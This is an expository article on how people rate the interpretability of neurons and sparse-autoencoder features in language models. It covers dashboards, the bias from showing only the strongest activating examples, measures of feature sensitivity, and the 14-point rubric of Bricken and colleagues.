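# Human ratings of how interpretable neural network features are

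## Neurons, dictionary features and the pages on which people judge them

Human interpretability ratings are scores that people give to parts of a neural network for how understandable they are. A rater looks at a page of text snippets on which one part of the network was active, tries to name what the snippets have in common, and then rates the part as interpretable or not, or on a numerical scale. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, use these scores to compare methods of breaking a network into parts and to support claims about how much of a network a person could in principle understand. The practice took its present shape in 2023 and 2024, in work on language models.

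### Why one neuron often means several things

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. A neuron is one unit of a layer. It produces one number for each token, called its activation, and it "fires" when that number is above zero. The natural way to understand a network would be to find out what each neuron fires on.

Neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model that they trained at the AI company Anthropic, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who knows only that this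 second neuron is active can infer very little about the text.

The leading explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. A layer may have 512 neurons, while the text contains many thousands of things worth tracking. Most of these are rare and seldom occur together, so the network can represent each one with its own combination of neurons, with only occasional interference. Each neuron then belongs to many combinations, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

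Superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons, since Bricken and colleagues also found them in models they had built to avoid superposition. They explain this with a small calculation. In it, a model has one on/off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

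### Features, sparse autoencoders and dictionaries

If a network stores concepts as combinations of neurons, the thing to look for is the combinations. A feature is one such combination: a direction in the space of a layer's activations, with its own activation on each token. The idea fits in one formula:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of all the neurons' activations on one token, **b** is a fixed offset (the bias), **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly feature *i* is active. The layer's activations on a token are roughly the bias plus a weighted sum of feature directions. There are usually more features than neurons, and on any token almost all of the weights are zero.

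A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a decomposition. Its first half, the encoder, takes in **x** and computes the feature activations, setting any negative value to zero. Its second half, the decoder, adds up the feature directions to rebuild **x**. Researchers train it to rebuild **x** accurately while keeping the feature activations few and small. The set of features an SAE learns is its dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to find monosemantic features, which each respond to only one concept.

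Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, learned from a layer of 512 neurons. Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Before judging the other features in their dictionary, Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million.

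Training an SAE produces a numbered list of directions without names, because no one specifies in advance which concepts it should find. A person or an automated system then has to work out what each feature represents.

### A dashboard, panel by panel

The page a rater sees for a feature is called its dashboard. One feature, number 3,450, fires on Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues label it A/1/3450, after the network, the dictionary and the feature's number.

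Most of the page consists of activating examples, snippets of text on which the feature fires. Each shows a token with four tokens of context on either side, and orange shading marks where the feature is active. The page groups the snippets into bands by activation strength, strongest first. Even a rater who reads no Arabic can spot the pattern, although the model often splits an Arabic character into two tokens and the feature typically fires only on the second.

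A histogram shows how often the feature fires at each strength. For A/1/3450, a program could also identify the tokens in Arabic script, since Arabic characters occupy known blocks of the Unicode standard. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Few concepts can be checked this way (Bricken and colleagues mention text about fantasy games as one that cannot), so on most dashboards the rater has to judge by eye.

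The next panel shows logit effects. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next, and the panel lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall most when the feature is active. For A/1/3450, most tokens have effects near zero, and a small separate group with large positive effects contains Arabic characters and the fragments that begin them. Sometimes the list alone is enough to identify the feature. On the public website Neuronpedia, which hosts dashboards for many models, the ten tokens that one feature promotes most are all forms or fragments of "dashboard" and "dash", with effects between 1.12 and 2.17. The tokens it suppresses, including "wine" and "bite", look like noise, and none has an effect stronger than −0.36.

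Bricken and colleagues' page also has an ablation display. The researchers set the feature to zero throughout a snippet, run the rest of the model again, and underline each token that the model now predicts better or worse. In one sample snippet, the model predicted all the Arabic tokens worse without A/1/3450 and the full stop better.

Other studies show raters only some of these panels. The crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) saw instructions, the tokens that activated the feature most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most under ablation, and example passages with activation values. Neuronpedia's pages, according to its guide *SAE Features*, also include correlated neurons, a machine-written explanation, and a box where visitors can type their own text and see whether the feature fires. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, the site's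 developers added that box because the examples that activate a feature most can mislead. The layouts resemble one another because Neuronpedia builds on an open-source library, introduced in the *sae-vis announcement post*, that reproduces Anthropic's design.

A page of activating examples cannot show the text that a feature misses. A/1/3450 does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different feature fires instead. Bricken and colleagues found this only by looking at Arabic text on which A/1/3450 did not fire.

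### One rating from start to finish

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced the gated sparse autoencoder (SAE) in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They describe a rating session they held to find out whether its features made as much sense to people as those of a standard SAE.

They first drew features at random from dictionaries trained on two language models, at different layers and at different sites within a layer. This gave 150 features from Pythia-2.8B for five raters and 192 from Gemma-7B for seven. Random sampling matters because researchers who pick features themselves tend to pick good ones. Bricken and colleagues, for example, say they cherry-picked the Arabic feature and its neighbours for ease of analysis. Studies usually also remove features that almost never fire, as *Towards Monosemanticity* did.

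The main ways to choose activating examples for each page are to take only the strongest or to take a spread across the whole range of activation. In this study, software built the dashboards with an open-source visualizer.

Raters got their features in random order, with nothing to indicate which SAE, site or layer each came from. This blinding keeps raters who hope the new method will win from scoring its features more generously. The exception was Gemma's attention layers. Because of a debugging problem, raters scored those features separately and so knew which site they came from.

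For each feature, the rater decided whether some explanation fitted its behaviour, especially on the examples with the highest activations. The rater typed the explanation, if there was one, and chose "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for whether the feature was interpretable. If feature A/1/3450 had come up, the rater would presumably have typed "Arabic script" and chosen "Yes".

To pool the answers, the team counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. They paired each gated SAE feature with a standard one from the same model, layer and site that the same rater had judged, so that a strict rater or a difficult layer would lower both scores. On average, the gated features scored 0.13 points higher than their matches, a difference so small that the team claimed only that the two kinds of SAE were comparable.

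Other studies use a different procedure at almost every step. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single blinded annotator, who was one of the paper's authors, scored 412 intervals from the activation ranges of 162 features and neurons, rating each interval separately on a rubric from 0 to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even guess what the neuron represented.

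### Why people do the judging

A session like this is slow and covers only a tiny sample of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used people anyway because "we do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment". The most promising alternative they tried was a measure of the total information in the SAE and its output, which would have let them calculate which dictionary was best, but it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed to them. The training loss measures how well an SAE rebuilds activations, not whether a person can understand its features. In 2024, the Gated SAE team wrote that there was still no consensus on how to gauge whether a feature is interpretable.

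Since then language models have taken over most of the work, both writing explanations and grading them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical dictionary at 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many for anyone to read through, and notes that manual inspection in earlier studies typically covered around a hundred. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o replaced human raters entirely, scoring anonymised dashboards from 1 to 5 for coherence. People now often check the language models' work. *C²R* (2026) had three annotators repeat a language model's scoring task on 30 features and reported a 97.3% match.

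Kim and colleagues argue that people are still needed, because when language models both write and grade the explanations, there is no outside reference to check them against, and an error the models share can go unnoticed. That is a good reason to keep some human ratings, but it doesn't show that those ratings are right, since there is no outside reference for them either.

### What a rater can mean by "interpretable"

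Calling a feature "interpretable" can mean three different things, and raters do not always know which one they mean.

The weakest claim is that the examples show a pattern, meaning that the rater can say what they share. The Gated SAE question comes close to this, since it asked raters mainly to explain the highest activations. Suppose that the strongest activations of the cat-and-car neuron all came from cats. A rater who saw only those would write "cat faces", answer "Yes", and be right about every example on the page, even though the neuron also responds to cars.

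A stronger claim is that the feature is monosemantic, meaning that it responds only to this pattern. To support it, a rater needs to see weak activations as well as strong ones and decide what counts as an exception. The Golden Gate Bridge feature of Templeton and colleagues fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, which one rater might count as a second meaning and another as a loose version of the first. The two author-raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) required a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples and in random samples from lower down, but they concede that they may still have been overconfident about features that were in fact polysemantic. A feature can also be correctly judged monosemantic yet cover only an arbitrary part of a concept. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that split a concept this way, for instance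 two that each fire on a haphazard half of the words to do with mathematics, and both look clean when judged separately.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the pattern. Activating examples alone can't establish this, because they only show when a feature fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call a reading based on them correlational rather than mechanistic. A control in *Towards Monosemanticity* shows that a feature can have a single, visible pattern that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features fired on only one token, such as "span" or "file". These patterns came from the text, because the network no longer computed anything sensible. The median automated score, which tests how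 well a language model can predict a feature's activations from an explanation, was higher for the shuffled network's features than for the real network's. The human annotator ranked them the other way round, partly because his rubric gave points for sensible logit effects and the shuffled features had none.

The dashboard includes the logit effects and ablation panels to supply this kind of evidence, and for A/1/3450 they do. When Bricken and colleagues fixed the feature at its maximum activation and let the model write, the output matched the Arabic-script interpretation. For many features, the panels are less informative. Liu and Deng found that, averaged across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent cluster of tokens, though the exact share depends on cut-offs they chose. Some of the other features may have effects that a list of tokens would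 not show, such as changing which earlier words the next layer attends to.

Some newer protocols therefore separate these questions. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators assessed an interpretation of what activates a feature, an interpretation of what the feature does to the output, and a functional interpretation. Neither annotator saw the system's scores or the other's.

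## Which examples raters see, and how strong activations mislead them

However raters define "interpretable", they judge a feature from a few dozen snippets picked from thousands. The simplest method is to pick the top examples, the snippets on which the feature fires most strongly. These can leave out a polysemantic unit's weaker responses, as happened with the cat-and-car neuron.

### Twenty examples that agree

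Suppose that a feature fires on 10,000 tokens of a corpus, with activations from just above 0 up to 11. Weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, and these invented figures follow that pattern:

| Activation | Tokens | Share to do with volcanoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 8,000 | 10% |
| 2 to 5 | 1,500 | 40% |
| 5 to 11 | 500 | 100% |

The 20 top examples all come from the last row and all mention a volcano, so the rater types "volcanoes" and calls the feature interpretable. But only 1,900 of the 10,000 activations, or 19%, relate to volcanoes (800, 600 and 500 from the three rows). The rater read the page correctly, so more care would not have helped.

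The choice of corpus can mislead in the same way. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gave an early example. The researchers looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. In one dataset, these sentences suggested that the neuron responded to song titles. In another, made up of 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences instead suggested that it responded to historical events or to sentences that begin with a date.

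Neuron 221 was not unusual. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a later survey, reports that neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The likely cause, according to the survey, is that BERT's activations for the four datasets fall into separate clusters, which a classifier could tell apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a neuron's axis then differ from one dataset to the next. The 2021 paper recommended that researchers test their readings on several datasets, because the top examples from a single dataset can look consistent.

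### The SoLU study

Anthropic ran into the problem of top examples in a study of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build language models whose neurons would be easier to interpret. They changed the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), multiplies each neuron's input by a weight that depends on the inputs to the other neurons:

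$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \cdot \text{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

The softmax weights add up to 1, and the largest inputs get most of that total. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A concept therefore fades if it is spread across many neurons instead of sitting on one. This was meant to lead training to put more concepts on single neurons.

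SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size.

They then tested whether people found the new neurons easier to interpret. At each of five model sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), they drew 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. Another 60 came from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. Some of the authors rated the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from.

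An annotator spent 1 to 2 minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 snippets in which it fired strongly. The snippets were a few paragraphs long, and shades of red showed how strongly the neuron fired on each token. The annotator marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

In models of up to 40 layers, the annotators accepted about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a gap of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be due to chance. The control model fell about halfway between the two, so the LayerNorm may account for part of the gain.

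Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank in the largest model. They suggest, among other explanations, that its neurons represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. If so, the score at that size partly reflected the time limit. They acknowledge that a quick look can miss a real pattern or accept a false one, and they contrast their 1 to 2 minutes with the two papers another team wrote about a handful of curve-detecting neurons in a vision model.

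The annotators also differed on the ordinary neurons. Two accepted about 40% of them and the third only about 20%, while all three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. After unblinding the data, the team discussed the difference and concluded that the third annotator had set a higher bar and was less willing to ignore small activations. They hesitated to draw strong conclusions from one person's scores.

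The difference does show how easily raters can discount weak firings that don't fit. The protocol encouraged this, because the 80% rule applied only to the strongest firings and the shading made those the easiest to see. An annotator who followed the instructions exactly would reward a feature for consistent strong firings and ignore the weaker ones.

### Why clean peaks stopped being evidence

The stricter scores raised SoLU's advantage from about 20 points to about 40, but this increase may be misleading because SoLU had shrunk many of the weak activations before annotators saw them. The pages showed activations before the extra LayerNorm, while the rest of the network received them after it.

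LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of a layer's activations, so (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.02, 0, 0.02, 0) produce the same output. A concept that spans many neurons can therefore produce tiny activations, never appear among the top 20 examples raters see, and still affect later layers at full strength.

To look for such concepts, Elhage and colleagues collected examples across the whole range of activation, before and after the LayerNorm. After the LayerNorm, neurons that had seemed interpretable fired on many more unrelated examples, especially at low activations. One author found the same thing when he sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. The sorting was informal and unblinded, but the team thought the effect was too large to be an artefact.

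They later added a caveat to the paper that top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped that neurons that are monosemantic at strong activations would tend to be monosemantic at weaker ones too, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least once researchers start optimising for monosemanticity at strong activations. They now call the measure "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" that aim to produce a monosemantic model.

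Optimising for consistent top examples makes them less reliable evidence of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 10 on volcanoes and about 9.5 on tax forms. Its top examples will probably mix the two, and a rater will reject it. Now suppose a new architecture cuts the response to tax forms to 0.95, and a later step scales it back up whenever no volcano is present. The top examples are now all volcanoes, so the rater accepts the neuron, although it responds to the same things as before. Without this optimisation, consistent top examples might have been weak evidence that the neuron's weaker activations were consistent too. Once designers select for consistent top examples, they can get them by shrinking the neuron's other responses so that raters no longer see them.

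### Scoring the whole range

In their later work on dictionary features, Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this weakness, which they saw in Anthropic's earlier studies. They divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from them. The annotator formed one hypothesis from the whole range and then scored how well it fit each interval. For the volcano feature, the hypothesis would score well in the top six intervals and badly in the bottom two, which would reveal the polysemantic part.

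The real features showed a milder version of the Arabic feature's pattern, with higher activation intervals more consistent with the annotator's hypothesis than lower ones.

One explanation they offer is that the SAE has learned a direction slightly off the right one. If the learned direction is off by 10 degrees, it still picks up 98% of the intended concept's strength (the cosine of 10 degrees), but it can also pick up up to 17% of the strength of an unrelated concept at right angles to the intended one (the sine). An unrelated concept with a strength of 10 would then produce an activation of up to 1.7, which would land in the lower intervals.

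Some weak activations look wrong to a rater but are correct. Bricken and colleagues also compared a feature that fires on DNA sequences with a simple program that looks for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In all but two of the displayed examples where the feature and the program disagreed, the feature had fired on real DNA. It fired on triplets with spaces between them, such as "TGG AGT", which the program missed. It also fired on "5'-", a prefix that introduces a sequence, and when the researchers switched the feature off, the model predicted the DNA after the prefix less well. A rater with no knowledge of genetics could easily score that snippet as inconsistent. A low score in the weak intervals can therefore reflect a flaw in the feature or a gap in the rater's knowledge, and it is not clear from the page which.

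### How much weight a weak activation deserves

Equal intervals do not contain equal numbers of activations. In the volcano example, six of the 11 intervals lie above 5, so more than half of an evenly drawn sample comes from the strongest 5% of activations. The same feature gets very different scores depending on how the examples are chosen or weighted:

| Choice of examples | Share to do with volcanoes |
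|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 100% |
| Equal numbers from 11 intervals | 67% |
| All activations, weighted by strength | 38% |
| All activations, counted equally | 19% |

(The 38% assumes average activations of 1, 3 and 7 in the three rows of the first table.)

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, raises this objection against the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Templeton and colleagues. Its author estimated by eye from the published graph that the bridge describes less than 10% of the feature's activations. On Anthropic's own automated scale, a median activation was irrelevant to the bridge. The feature's page shows samples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, which makes the weak activations, which are the majority, look like a small part of the whole. The commentator would have preferred deciles (ten groups with equal numbers of activations),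 or at least a label giving each interval's share of the total.

One reply to the commentary agrees that top examples should not define a feature, but argues that strong activations should count for more because removing them harms the model's predictions more than removing weak ones. It therefore favors measuring the share of a feature's total activation that fits the concept. Bricken and colleagues make a similar case for their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. They say that the argument for larger models rests on conjecture and rules of thumb. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, applies the same preference to an automated score by weighting each example by its activation as a fraction of the feature's maximum.

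How to weight a feature's activations depends on how the feature will be used. Weighting by strength is sensible for describing what the feature contributes to the model's output, provided that nothing downstream rescales small activations, as the LayerNorm did in the SoLU models. It is less suitable if the feature serves as an alarm. The commentary describes a hypothetical system that shuts a model down whenever its "code error" feature fires too much. If most of the weak firings have nothing to do with code errors, the alarm will go off constantly, and a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some real errors. Designing such an alarm requires a count that treats every firing equally, which a rating based on intervals does not supply.

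### Text on which the feature stays silent

All of these samples come from text on which the feature fired, so they can't show the cases of its concept that it misses. Elhage and colleagues listed this among the risks of their method. Their annotators saw tokens on which a neuron did not fire only when those tokens shared a snippet with tokens on which it did. A neuron that responded to half the cases of its supposed concept would have looked the same as one that responded to all of them.

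Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separate the two properties as conditional probabilities:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature fires})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{concept present})$$

A dashboard is enough to estimate specificity. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because someone first has to find where the concept occurs, and most concepts are too vague for a simple search. Anthropic's researchers had their language model, Claude, rate 160,000 snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance to each of four concepts, then checked whether the matching feature fired on the relevant snippets. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to give enough data. The features for the other three did not match their labels perfectly. The researchers found some evidence that several features each cover part of a broad topic, but could not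 say whether this explains all the mismatches.

One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption. SAE training limits how many features are active at once, so a general "mathematics" feature may stay off whenever an "algebra" feature fires. The "mathematics" feature then misses algebra, but its dashboard would still look fine.

The filtering method depends on the label, so a good feature will seem insensitive if its label is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu avoided labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each feature, they collected the ten text snippets on which it fired most strongly and five more sampled with more weight on strong activations. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to write ten texts similar to these snippets, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts on which it fired. For a feature that responds to watermelons, the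 test is whether it also fires on new sentences about watermelons.

They drew 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and kept those that fired in at least 15 places in 2 million tokens. They also cut each feature's own snippets to about 20 tokens and required the feature to still fire on at least 90% of them, so that short length could not explain a failure on the new texts. Only 2,061 passed.

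Most of these features did well. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. That 6% is a smaller share than the paper's phrase "many interpretable features" might suggest. Across all the features that passed, sensitivity correlated only weakly with the interpretability score (0.24), so a high score is a poor guide to how much a feature misses.

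A low score could simply mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check, the researchers ran a blinded test with human annotators, using only features with high interpretability scores. Each of the 102 questions showed several activating examples and one new text, and the annotator rated the new text as indistinguishable from the examples, closely related, weakly related or unrelated. In 62 questions, the new text was an imitation that had not activated the feature. Annotators rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 genuine activating texts. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated.

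A person reading the dashboard would therefore have expected these features to fire where they did not. The features may detect their concepts unreliably, or each may detect something narrower that the annotators didn't notice. Tian and colleagues' test cannot distinguish these explanations, but in both cases a rater would write a label that overstates how consistently the feature fires for the concept.

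Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. Larger dictionaries also scored lower in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues tested at smaller scales. Among dictionaries of the same size, those with more features active at once were slightly more sensitive.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, got a different result for TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features on each input. They measured sensitivity by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the features that fired on the original still fired on the paraphrase. When they varied width and *k* separately, width made almost no difference, but the average sensitivity of the less common features fell from 0.645 at *k* = 32 to 0.497 at *k* = 128. Over the same range, the SAE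 got better at reconstructing the model's activations, which is the usual measure of quality. The two studies used different tests, and Huang and colleagues' dictionaries had at most 12,288 features, so the cause of the decline may depend on scale and design.

They attribute the losses to the cut-off in a TopK SAE, where a feature that only just makes the cut can lose its place when a small change of wording pushes a competitor above it. The feature failed to fire on the paraphrase in 94.1% of the instances closest to the cut-off and 0.6% of those furthest above it. A feature's strongest activations tend to lie well above the cut-off, so the top examples shown to raters mostly come from where the feature is most dependable as well as most coherent.

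A feature can stop firing on a paraphrase without being faulty. Huang and colleagues point out that some of the less common features may respond to particular words, which a paraphrase removes. If a feature fires on the word "sorry" and a rater has labelled it "apologies", it will not fire on the paraphrase "I regret this", and the error is in the label.

Neither study provides much evidence about very rare features. Tian and colleagues first filtered out features that fired in fewer than 15 places in 2 million tokens. Huang and colleagues' least frequent group of features fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. By comparison, the average feature in the million-feature dictionary fires on about 0.01% of tokens, since about 107 features are active on each token.

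## Rubrics and scales

Raters look at examples for a feature and then score it. Bricken and colleagues wrote the most detailed rubric of the early studies, which allows up to 14 points per feature. Other researchers ask raters for a yes or no, one of three labels, or a number from 0 to 100. Each scale loses different information about the raters' impressions.

### Fourteen points in six steps

Bricken and colleagues print their rubric in an appendix. The rater works through it in order:

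1. Form an interpretation of the feature from the tokens it promotes and from its activating examples at every strength.
2. Rate confidence in that interpretation from 0 to 3.
3. Rate how well the strongly activating tokens, which the page shows in bold, fit the interpretation, from 0 to 5.
4. Rate how well the promoted tokens fit it, from 0 to 3.
5. If some promoted tokens do not fit, give 1 point if there is a gap in size between their effects and the effects of those that do. Otherwise give 0.
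6. Rate how specific the interpretation is, from 0 to 3.

The highest possible total is 14 (3 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 3), although the separate maximums add up to 15. Step 5 applies only when some promoted tokens do not fit, and a rater who has found such tokens will not give full marks in step 4.

Step 5 can restore a point lost in step 4. For example, a hypothetical feature that fires on baking recipes might promote "flour", "dough" and "yeast" with effects of about 2, and "Senate" with an effect of 0.4. The rater gives it 2 points in step 4, because "Senate" does not fit, and 1 point in step 5, because the effect on "Senate" is so much weaker. The total is 3 points, the same as for a feature whose promoted tokens all fit. If "Senate" also had an effect of 2, the feature would get only 2 points.

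Features tend to have small effects on tokens unrelated to them. Bricken and colleagues suspect that superposition is the cause. The network would probably perform better if those effects were zero, but it can't make them zero while features share neurons.

In step 6, "specific" refers to the rater's description, not to where the feature fires. Without this step, a rater could describe every feature as "English text" and find that nearly every token fits. The drawback is that features that really are broad score lower. A strict rater might give 1 out of 3 to a feature that fires on all French text, even though it is easy to understand.

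The instructions do not define the intermediate confidence levels, such as 1 and 2, so another team using the rubric would have to decide for itself how they differ.

### Two features with 11 points each

Adding up the steps can give very different features the same score. Here are two invented ones:

| Step | "Harbour" feature | Court feature |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (0–3) | 3 | 2 |
| Fit of the activating tokens (0–5) | 5 | 3 |
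| Fit of the promoted tokens (0–3) | 0 | 3 |
| Separation (0–1) | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity of the interpretation (0–3) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

The "harbour" feature fires only on that word, but the tokens it promotes look random. The court feature promotes "verdict" and "defendant" and fires mostly on trial reports, but some of the bold tokens come from restaurant reviews.

The "harbour" feature may be a pattern in the text that the network never uses. Many features from Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network were like this, and such a feature can score 11 on the rubric. The court feature probably does affect the output, but it may be polysemantic. A researcher would want to ablate the first feature and collect more examples for the second, and the total score does not show which is needed.

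The tie also depends on how many points each step is worth. If the four main steps were each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, the "harbour" feature would average 0.75 and the court feature 0.82. Confidence and fit also overlap, since a rater is usually confident because the tokens fit. Clean activating examples therefore raise the score twice.

More generally, the 2026 paper *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers call a unit monosemantic by several different criteria: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a concept, it has a short description, it plays a single causal role, or it can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The paper includes only two in its definition of monosemanticity: the unit matches a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further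 would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. On this view, most of the 14 points measure how easily people can understand a feature. The points for promoted tokens bear indirectly on its causal role, and none of the steps tests whether the feature could be split.

### Medians of 0 and 12

Bricken and colleagues used the rubric to compare features with neurons. One blinded author, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, an average of about 2.5 of the 11 intervals for each. Intervals from the same feature share an interpretation, so the 412 scores provide less information than 412 independent judgments would.

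Neurons had a median score of 0, because a rater who can't form an interpretation in step 1 has nothing to be confident in or to compare the tokens with. Feature intervals had a median of 12, two points below the maximum. An interval with that score must have at least 3 of the 5 points for fit and at least one point for logit effects, which is arguably a good score on every part of the rubric.

The paper also reports that, "very subjectively", features scoring above 8 were quite interpretable. This is a much weaker standard than 12. A feature can score 9 with full marks for confidence, promoted tokens and specificity, even if none of its activating tokens fit the interpretation.

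Confidence, promoted tokens and specificity all concern the feature as a whole, so only the fit of the activating tokens has to change from one activation interval to the next. If a rater gives the other three criteria the same marks throughout, a feature with an excellent top interval will score at least 9 in every other interval, including those full of unrelated text. Scoring the whole range was meant to expose such intervals, but the rubric may partly hide them.

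The median score does not depend on the cutoff for calling a feature interpretable. If passing had required more than 11 points instead of more than 8, at least half of the feature intervals would still have passed. The percentage of features counted as interpretable would be much more sensitive to this choice, because every feature scoring between the two cutoffs would be reclassified.

### How far to trust the score

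One complaint about the study is that it describes its procedure vaguely. The main text reports that features scored 12 but describes the rubric in one sentence, without explaining what earns a point. The appendix fills in some of this but has no worked examples. A reader can accept that features are far easier to interpret than neurons and still not know how much a person understands about a feature that scores 12, or whether that is enough to be useful. Readers can check for themselves, because Bricken and colleagues published the dashboards for the whole dictionary and suggest sorting them at random and repeating the experiment.

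Relying on one rater is a more serious weakness, especially since the rater, Jermyn, was an author. He wrote the rubric with a colleague, Nick Turner, and helped draft the paper. In a shorter summary post, Bricken and colleagues refer only to a "blinded human evaluator", which suggests an outsider. Blinding would not have stopped Jermyn from scoring generously overall, and there was no second rater to show whether he did.

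A generous rater would score neurons higher too, so generosity is a poor explanation for the 12-point gap between features and neurons. It could explain why the features scored 12 rather than, say, 9, so the comparison is much more reliable than the absolute score.

Two automated tests in the same paper also favoured features. In one, the language model Claude got an explanation of a feature and had to say which tokens the feature promotes, from a list in which half were random. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing. This supports the human raters' preference for features over neurons, but it is less favourable to features, since 74% is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

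People also disagree about whether rubrics should give points for logit effects. The best argument for doing so is that the SAE is trained only on the layer's activations, so if a feature that fires on Arabic text also promotes Arabic tokens, the match is evidence that the network uses the feature.

Promoted tokens can also improve the interpretation. One feature in Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary fires most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical text. A rater who saw only these strongest activations would write "the word 'the' in mathematics" and count the feature's activations on "special" and "this" as mistakes. But the feature promotes words such as "denominator", which suggests that it marks places where a mathematical noun phrase is about to continue, and "special" and "this" fit that interpretation.

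The rater uses the promoted tokens to form the interpretation in step 1 and then awards points in step 4 if the interpretation fits those tokens, so some agreement is guaranteed. The rubric also ignores suppressed tokens, so a feature that mainly makes certain words less likely can lose points for no good reason.

The logit effects can overstate what a feature does. Bricken and colleagues give three possible reasons. The effects may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, the feature may fire only where other features have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely, or the approximation used to calculate them may be poor. They checked the Arabic feature by ablating it and do not think these problems arise in practice. However, their model had only one layer, and a list of promoted tokens can miss more of what a feature does in a deeper network.

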